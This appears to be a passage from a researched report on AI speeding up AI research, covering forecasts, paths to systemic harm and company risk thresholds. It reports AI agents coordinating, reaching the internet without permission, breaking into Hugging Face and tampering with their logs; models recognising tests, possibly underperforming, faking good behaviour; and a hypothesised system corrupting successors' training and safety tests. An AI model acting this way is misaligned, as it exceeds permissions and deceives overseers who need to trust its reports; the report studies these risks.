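Naam judged the scenario's forecast much more harshly by using different tasks. The forecast was that by July 2026 the best AI systems would have a time horizon of 11 hours, meaning they would complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the time horizon that July was about 15 minutes, some 44 times shorter. This does not refute the forecast, which was about benchmark tasks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every five points on its index roughly double the time horizon. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about 11 hours, almost exactly as forecast.

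The latest revision came in November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

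METR's report implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. So either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, AI is making progress only about 1.24 times as fast. That would have surprised few people. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

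Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their new date. Extending the trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their old model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's study of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not establish why their model had failed.

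### Surprises in both directions

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would reach the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put it at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, and AI did reach it by then. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon (the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability) to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

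Even people who follow AI full-time have underestimated its recent progress. A METR forecaster who writes for Planned Obsolescence published predictions for 2026 in January and by the next month found those for software engineering "much too conservative". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes its author's surprise at Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, and then again at Opus 4.6. Forecasters can expect an occasional model to beat their trend line, but several in a row suggest that the line was too low.

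But forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In a survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI helped analyse, participants expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to be 88%, but it was 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Moving every forecast date earlier to correct for past caution would have made the SWE-Bench forecast worse.

A trend can also change before the available data show it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), published on November 30, 2025, argued that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. Its most recent data came from the third quarter of that year. METR later dated the acceleration at Anthropic from October, so the paper's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence available but already out of date when it appeared.

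### What hides the evidence

Gains on a test have to shrink as scores approach 100%, however fast the models are improving, so shrinking gains don't by themselves show that progress is slowing. El Louadi's paper presents shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a sign of diminishing returns. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose.

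AI systems are also nearing the maximum score on tests of AI research skills. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-Bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Mythos Preview. On CORE-Bench, which asks AI systems to reproduce the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months, and one of its creators declared it solved. The last few points may be meaningless, because tests contain mistakes. For example, about 6% of the labels in one part of ImageNet, a standard collection of images, are wrong or ambiguous. If AI progress accelerated after a test reached this stage, the scores would not show it.

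Clark also notes that AI systems already recognise when someone is testing them. A high score still shows that a model can do the task, since recognising a test cannot give it skills it lacks, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model could in principle underperform on purpose. Behaviour is a larger problem for forecasts, because how soon a company hands its research over to AI depends partly on whether it trusts the systems to work unsupervised. If a model behaves better during tests than at work, the company may hand over too much too early, then take much of the work back after one bad incident.

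Outsiders also see a company's best models late or not at all. The Indian Express reports that METR's study covered three recent unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026. These models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

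Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, many of whom had expected this. According to the paper's summary, 17 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. By a stricter count, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer about AI that can speed up AI research expected companies to keep it internal, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for keeping it internal was that a released model also helps competitors. Others pointed out that a chip serving customers cannot run research at the same time. But ten participants mentioned that companies need revenue and investors, so they cannot hold back their best products for long.

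Companies' own reports do not supply the missing information. METR reviewed both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report did not consider that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

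Information about spending is even scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest unknowns as how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets among staff, data, experiments and running AI assistants, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The budget split matters because it indicates what would run short first. Outsiders are often unsure even about basic facts. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario in February 2026, they could not tell whether any company had completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which had been released a year earlier.

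### What better data could settle

Much of this uncertainty exists only because companies don't publish their budgets, the scores of their unreleased models or how much compute each new method saves. They could also measure uplift with randomised trials instead of staff polls. Publishing all this data would probably rule out some of the exponents in the opening table.

Harder tests would also help. METR asked its forecasters to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Such a result would therefore remove most of the disagreement between the groups, but both would still put the chance at about one in five. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench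 benchmark, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

Even precise measurements would leave a wide range of possible dates. Suppose researchers established that the exponent was 1.1, give or take 0.02. If efficiency were tripling yearly at the start, it would reach infinity in the model after anywhere from 7.6 to 11.4 years. The exponent could also change as inputs ran short or AI took over more of the research.

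METR's study at Anthropic suggests that much would remain uncertain even with full access. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

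Forecasters cannot use data to date a discovery that nobody has made yet. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that researchers cannot recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, so a forecast based on today's methods can predict too little progress or too much. A new method might allow more progress than current methods can, or further progress might depend on a method that takes twenty years to arrive.

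People's decisions add uncertainty that measurement cannot remove, because forecasts can influence those decisions. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecast on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and in the same post they urged companies to pause it. If companies or governments take that advice and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong.

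## How rapid AI progress could spread harm through society

Rapid AI progress is dangerous mainly when the people and institutions that must respond to it cannot keep up. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Automated AI research directly produces more capable systems, while safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand and respond could all fall behind.

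Ord gives this as a reason for concern but does not test it. The claim about safety research is the most doubtful, since Claude agents have already beaten human researchers on one safety problem that had a clear score. Deliberation is harder to speed up because people have to do it.

This imbalance could cause systemic harm in six ways: defences lag, leads widen, rivals react, warnings disappear, flaws pass from one AI system to the next, and many institutions fail at once. So far, evidence supports only individual steps.

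### Defences that fall behind

Suppose AI makes new kinds of attack on hospital computers possible, and hospitals need 60 days to install a fix for each. If one new kind appears each year, hospitals are vulnerable for about a sixth of the time. If ten appear each year, a new one arrives about every five weeks, before hospitals have fixed the last, so they are always vulnerable even though they install fixes as fast as before.

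Other delays have the same effect. The periods below are only illustrative.

| Delay | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|
| 60 days to install a software fix | 20 months |
| 1 year to make and deliver a vaccine | 10 years |
| 2 years to pass a law | 20 years |
| 4-year term of office | 40 years |

How far defences lag depends on the field. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in computer security, because AI can speed up both. For example, AI has already found many of the recently disclosed flaws in OpenSSL. But somebody still has to install each fix, and a hospital may first need to test it and take equipment out of service.

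Biology is less favourable to defenders, because vaccines need factories and clinics while a virus spreads by itself. Models that can help design a dangerous virus might also arrive before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. The delays in making and delivering vaccines are real, but the claim that AI will speed up attacks enough to overwhelm defences is conjecture.

### Leads that widen and rivals who react

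If two companies follow the same path three months apart, faster progress widens the gap in capability between them. At ten times today's pace, the follower would lack progress that now takes 30 months, though it would still be only three months behind. The best models have gained roughly 17 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the gap would grow from about 4 points to about 42, which is twice the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

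The gap would shrink again once the leader slowed down. If the leader reached a ceiling, the follower would reach it three months later unless something stopped it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals, especially states, can match the best AI systems within months. A temporary lead therefore matters most if its holder uses it to gain something that others cannot take back.

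*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives examples of such gains. A company or country might buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulations in its own favour. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and that territory still makes it powerful. A technological advantage can therefore have lasting effects, although an AI company might have months to use one rather than the centuries Russia had.

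A lead in AI could also upset the balance of power within a country. Courts and legislatures can restrain a government only if they understand what it is doing in time to respond. If the government had AI systems 30 months more advanced than theirs, it might find ways around each ruling faster than they could object. Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Loyal AI systems could remove that check, though this danger is still hypothetical.

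Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive lead in AI could cause states to threaten or take pre-emptive action. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to missile defence. A nuclear power with an effective shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rival might strike before the shield is finished. Similarly, a state that expects a rival's AI lead to leave it permanently weaker might attack if it thinks that waiting is worse than fighting. Even a false rumour of an intelligence explosion might prompt such an attack.

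Speed makes such mistakes more likely. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier. His account is good evidence about the dangers of haste, but it comes from one participant in a nuclear crisis, and how states would respond to an AI lead is much less certain. Chan and colleagues also note that the balance of power could be preserved if AI spreads to many countries, and that AI could make the world more stable if it mainly helps defenders.

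### Warnings that disappear

At today's pace, AI developers get many warnings. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to complete computer security tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident was serious, but people discovered it and could learn from it.

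There have been many smaller incidents. In September, Olson reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which leading models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

Rapid AI progress could leave people little or no chance to learn from serious but recoverable failures. Suppose models cause such failures only within a 10-point range of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Below that range they are too weak to do much damage, and above it people can no longer stop them. At 17 points a year, progress through the range takes seven months, and a company that releases a model every three months will release two or three within it. At ten times that pace, it takes three weeks, and the same company has about a one-in-four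 chance of releasing even one. Releasing models more often would provide more warnings but would not give people more time to investigate them.

Nobody knows whether such a range exists or how wide it would be. Companies also test models between releases, so they might see warnings that the public does not. The loss of warnings is therefore a greater danger for regulators and other outsiders than for the companies, unless the companies share what they find.

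### Flaws that pass to successors

An AI system that helps build its successor may write training tasks, grade the answers and design the safety tests. If it has aims its developers did not intend, it could choose training data that encourages the same aims in the successor and design tests that fail to detect them. The successor could then do the same to the next system. Ord warns that a single system could deliberately corrupt every later one in this way.

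A flaw can also spread by accident. If an AI grader tends to mistake confident answers for correct ones, the next model trained on its scores will learn to sound confident, and may then be an even worse grader.

Some evidence supports parts of this path. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their actions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early experiments in which language models seemed to fake good behaviour because of longer-term goals. But Chan and colleagues give no example of a system deliberately passing its aims to a successor, so the full path is still conjecture.

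People would find it hard to check all the research that AI systems could produce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, assuming such systems need no more computing power than today's models. A company with 5,000 human researchers would then have at least 400 AI researchers for each human. It would need other AI systems to do most of the checking, and nobody yet knows how to make such oversight reliable. Its staff might also lose the expertise to spot mistakes as they did less of the research themselves.

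However, good aims could also pass from one system to the next. A trustworthy AI system might examine its successor more thoroughly than any human team could. Much therefore depends on whether the first system to take over this work is trustworthy, which is hard to establish if the company is in a hurry.

### Many institutions failing at once

Suppose ten payment companies each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail on the same day is one in 100 billion billion. If all ten companies use the same model and every failure comes from a flaw in that model, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, payments stop at all ten companies at once three or four times a year.

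Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures could become linked if essential institutions share AI models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. Rapid progress could make linked failures more likely. If each new model is far better than the last, institutions have a strong reason to adopt the best one immediately and little time to test it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how small failures can spread through other networks, as when a trading error triggers a chain of automated responses or a power station failure spreads through a grid. These examples make it plausible that an AI failure could spread too, but they do not show how likely that is. Using several suppliers might help less than it seems, since Kirgis and colleagues' research agents failed in much the same ways on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.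 But a company that repairs a shared model can protect all its customers at once.

Even a very large breakdown might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for human extinction or irreversible collapse must also explain why people could not intervene, adapt or rebuild. Evidence that AI could stop payments or cut off power does not rule out any of these responses.

### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

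MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much wider range of challenges, including new weapons, mass persuasion, the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space. They then discuss an objection to preparing for all of them now, which is that people should work only on making superintelligent AI share human aims. On this view, AI that doesn't share those aims will take control and nothing else will matter, while AI that does can solve the remaining problems better than anyone can today.

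They accept this argument for some problems. There is little point in expanding the search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But some dangers could arrive before the AI meant to deal with them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize power. The group would then control the more advanced systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to remove it.

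Other solutions take years however good the advice is. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn about the technology, and voters may have to wait until the next election to replace a leader. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Most countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them, so rivals might agree in advance to share, but a country that has already won has little reason to.

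This is a convincing case against leaving all preparation until later, but it does not show that early preparation will work. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that many of the most important developments may be ones nobody has imagined.

### Harm without a sudden jump

Smooth progress could also outpace safeguards. Suppose AI's capacity to cause harm starts at 50 and grows by 30% a year, while society's capacity to control it starts at 100 and grows by 10%. The capacity for harm overtakes the capacity for control after about four years, without any sudden jump. If the capacity for harm grew ten times as fast, this would take about three months. These quantities have no agreed scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap can be safe if controls still have enough margin. But the example shows that a faster pace may change only how much warning people get.

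Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden AI takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where AI has filled public debate with falsehoods, made household devices easy to attack, expanded surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve.

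This scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate where the threshold for collapse lies. Much would depend on how fast society recovers. If each shock takes two years to repair, society can recover between shocks that come every three years, but the damage builds up if they come every year. Faster AI progress could therefore turn a series of manageable problems into an accumulative catastrophe.

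*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence more slowly, without a collapse or a disobedient AI. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

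People might choose every step of this process. A company that insisted that humans make its decisions could lose customers to one that did not, and a country that protected human jobs could fall behind its rivals. Average living standards might rise for years, which would hide the loss of control. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would face the same competition.

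The main objection to this argument is that labour's share of output has stayed roughly constant for more than a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI could replace human thought in almost any job. The argument also depends on whether people could use votes, taxes and ownership to keep control after the economy no longer needed their work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

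If Kasirzadeh is right, danger first appears in ordinary problems such as fraud, cyberattacks and loss of trust, especially when they happen faster than society can repair the damage. The first signs would, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, be changes in who earns income, pays taxes and makes decisions. Watching for a jump in AI ability would not be enough in either case.

### How slow adoption could limit the damage

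Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. Their argument has three stages, explained in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In their original essay, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, they expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades".

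The argument is most convincing where the delay has little to do with AI's ability. To adopt an AI tool, a law firm has to retrain its staff, protect its clients' secrets and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If a tool takes a year to develop and five years to adopt, developing it in a month shortens the process from six years to just over five. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that better AI may remove fewer of these barriers than people often assume.

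So far, employment figures fit this view. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was average. The writer Derek Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable to AI. But these figures reflect AI that still needs supervision, so they are weak evidence about systems that could do a whole job alone or help a company reorganise around them.

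According to O'Reilly, Narayanan does not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to slow adoption. *What will be left for us to work on?*, published on Kapoor and Narayanan's website, more cautiously argues that their framework holds unless a discontinuity, perhaps caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

Slow adoption would protect against some paths to harm much better than others. If hospitals, banks and governments hand over few decisions to AI, one faulty model cannot disable them all, and people keep more of their economic power. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their optimism about attacks relies on society's ability to strengthen its defences. Slow adoption could make this harder, because a hospital that takes years to adopt AI will also take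 years to adopt AI-based security.

Slow adoption of AI across the economy would also do little to prevent flaws from passing between AI systems, because that happens inside the companies that adopt AI fastest. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the economy will adopt AI slowly, serious danger could appear in cyberattacks or inside AI companies long before AI causes mass unemployment, so a healthy job market would not show that AI was safe.

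### What faster science could bring

An intelligence explosion could also bring forward cures and other inventions by years or decades. If a treatment that prevents 500,000 deaths a year arrived ten years early, it would prevent 5 million more deaths. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes. They also cite evidence that richer societies invest more in safety and are less likely to go to war.

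AI might also help people reason and cooperate. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. AI systems could also check whether countries are keeping to an agreement, or help rivals find a deal without revealing their secrets to each other.

However, many benefits face the same delays as defences. A new drug needs clinical trials, factories and doctors willing to prescribe it, so patients might gain little in the first months of an intelligence explosion, when some of the risks could already be high. Chan and colleagues also point out that progress at the current pace would eventually help deliver many of the same benefits. Slowing down would mostly postpone them, whereas a loss of human control could be permanent. But the loss is also permanent for people who die waiting for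 a cure, and the delay would achieve nothing unless people used the extra time to strengthen defences.

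## How graded risk frameworks treat self-improvement

Companies and governments have tried to prepare for faster AI progress by defining levels of AI ability in advance. Some frameworks only describe how able a system is, which can help people discuss progress but does not oblige anyone to slow down or add safeguards. Others attach such duties to a level, but these only work if somebody notices in time that a system has reached it.

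### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides the path to AGI into levels of performance. Above the lowest level, it compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
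|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

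The other dimension is generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and thought no system had reached a higher general level.

They also graded autonomy, meaning how much of the work people hand over, and listed example risks for each grade.

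| Autonomy level | What the AI does | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Automates minor steps under full human control | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | Does substantial work, but only when asked | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Works as an equal partner | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | Leads the work while a person guides it | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
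| 5. Agent | Works fully autonomously | Misalignment, concentration of power |

More capable systems can operate with more autonomy, but designers can choose to give them less. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable only with superintelligence or Exceptional AGI, which outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive work. Companies let agents work unsupervised without waiting for proof that a model had reached that level. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that autonomy can cause trouble well before such proof exists.

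Morris and colleagues wrote briefly that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system that can learn new skills may reach the next level especially quickly. They also warned that international relations could become unstable if AI moved through the levels faster than regulation or diplomacy could follow.

The levels are poorly suited to tracking such a change. If skilled adults' scores on a task follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, Competent starts at 100, Expert at about 119 and Exceptional at about 135. An AI system that gains 15 points a year takes 28 months to go from Competent to Exceptional, while one that improves ten times as fast takes less than three months. The faster system soon reaches Superhuman, which has no upper limit, so most of an intelligence explosion could happen within a single level.

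The framework also has no separate grade for AI research. A general system receives the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. If a model were superhuman at 30 tasks out of 100, including everything needed to improve AI, but only Emerging at the other 70, it would rate as Emerging AGI. Rapid progress in a narrow set of skills could produce such a model. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish each model's full mix of levels, which would reveal the superhuman skills that the overall rating omits.

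They deliberately proposed no benchmark, and left open which tasks to include and what share a system must pass. Later authors have found other gaps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to having only two grades of generality and proposed five. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework has no set procedure for revising the levels and that certification is still tied to the institution that wrote them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step and argues that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people.

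### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches duties to levels of AI ability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be listed, an ability must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. Self-improvement fits this last condition least well, since OpenAI includes it because of the risk of a "hard-to-track" acceleration.

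A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the researchers' situation in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and either of two indicators is enough:

- The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is that the model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

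For a model at High, the framework lists only security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

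In July 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its three GPT-5.6 models had reached the High threshold for self-improvement, and in September it judged the same of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company to meet the High threshold. This wording doesn't rule out that an unreleased model met it earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it.

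OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what kind of evidence goes into such a rating. It describes five internal tests:

- The model looks for the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. Each had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.
- It writes fast, correct code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- It speeds up the training of a small language model on one high-end chip.
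- It has five hours and one chip to improve an existing small model through post-training.
- It attempts 72 problems of the kind set in data science competitions.

Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs (78%), which was below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a couple of lucky or unlucky attempts could decide whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI also cautioned that success at training a small model does not show that Astra could plan and carry out a full-scale training run.

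OpenAI defines the High threshold by how much a model helps its researchers, but these tests measure what the model can do by itself. A model that fixes three-quarters of difficult bugs alone might help a researcher a great deal, or only a little if its wrong answers take hours to rule out. A randomised trial among OpenAI's staff would come closer to measuring that help.

Reaching High for self-improvement also added no new duty on the framework's own list for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra was already rated High for biological and chemical risks, and that rating requires security controls of the same standard. OpenAI did increase monitoring and check the model's alignment, but thezvi doubts that these steps would be enough when it mattered most. The rating is still useful as a warning, because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that by this point it would need to have made significant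 progress on the research, operations and security required for Critical.

No model has triggered the Critical threshold for self-improvement, but GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity suggests what a "halt" might involve. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out this level. In the meantime, it encrypted saved versions of the model, restricted access to them, extended its monitoring, and paused any work with the model that did not yet comply with the new safeguards. The framework permits such a quick release because a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it judges adequate. A halt over self-improvement might have to last much longer, because safeguards against hackers are better understood than safeguards for a company whose research is running five times as fast as before.

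### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to May 2026. In March 2025, the company split its threshold for AI research into two. The lower threshold was AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was AI that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. For a model that crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

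On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But the company admitted that such a determination was becoming harder to make with confidence and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This was sensible because the safeguard no longer depended on an uncertain judgment about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

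Two weeks later, a complete rewrite of the policy, version 3.0, took effect. Its threshold for AI research was AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that the threshold refers to the pace of overall capability improvement. It said this did not significantly change the policy.

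Under the productivity reading, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March would have put the company well past the threshold, but under the reading Anthropic chose it would not. The chosen reading is better for judging risk because society has to respond to new capabilities, not to how much work researchers get done. However, it is harder to measure and will usually take effect later.

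Versions 3.2 and 3.3 left this threshold unchanged, according to Anthropic's summaries. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between regular reports.

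In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of its progress. METR's later study implied that AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which would also put Anthropic below that threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm this.

The baselines also differ. The policy refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared Anthropic's models with their own pace before October 2025. If that pace was already faster than progress in 2018 to 2024, a further increase of 1.7 times could be enough to reach the threshold, but if it was slower, Anthropic would have further to go. A company could therefore use the same data to argue in good faith that it had or had not crossed the threshold.

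Version 3.1 also states more clearly that Anthropic may pause development even when its policy does not require it. This gives the company flexibility in an unforeseen emergency, but it is a much weaker safeguard than a requirement to pause.

### Google DeepMind's framework and a comparison

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research, acceleration and automation. Google reaches the acceleration level when it has used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully replace any team of Google researchers working on AI, at a similar total cost. The company runs early-warning tests that are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches a level.

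The automation level is easier to interpret than OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" because it specifies the work and the cost. It is also demanding, since a model that could do the work of every team but one, or of all of them at three times the cost, would not qualify. Either model would still change the pace of research, and the acceleration level is meant to cover such cases.

| Level | Trigger | Main evidence | Who decides | What follows |
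|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Like giving each researcher a strong engineering assistant | Internal tests of research tasks | OpenAI's leadership, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast for several months | Tests of ability, or the speed of actual progress | The same | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
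| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of overall AI progress | Trends in model scores, interviews and staff reports | Anthropic, with a trust that can request outside review | Risk reports and published safety goals; the company may also pause |
| Google DeepMind, both levels | Substantial acceleration, or full automation of any AI research team | Early-warning tests | Google's internal governance bodies | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |

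In every row, the company that would have to slow down makes the decision. Its staff know the most about the model, so they have to be involved. But the company stands to lose money, and perhaps its lead, from a rating that could stop its research. The closer the evidence is to the threshold, the more this conflict of interest can influence the result.

### Systemic risk in European law

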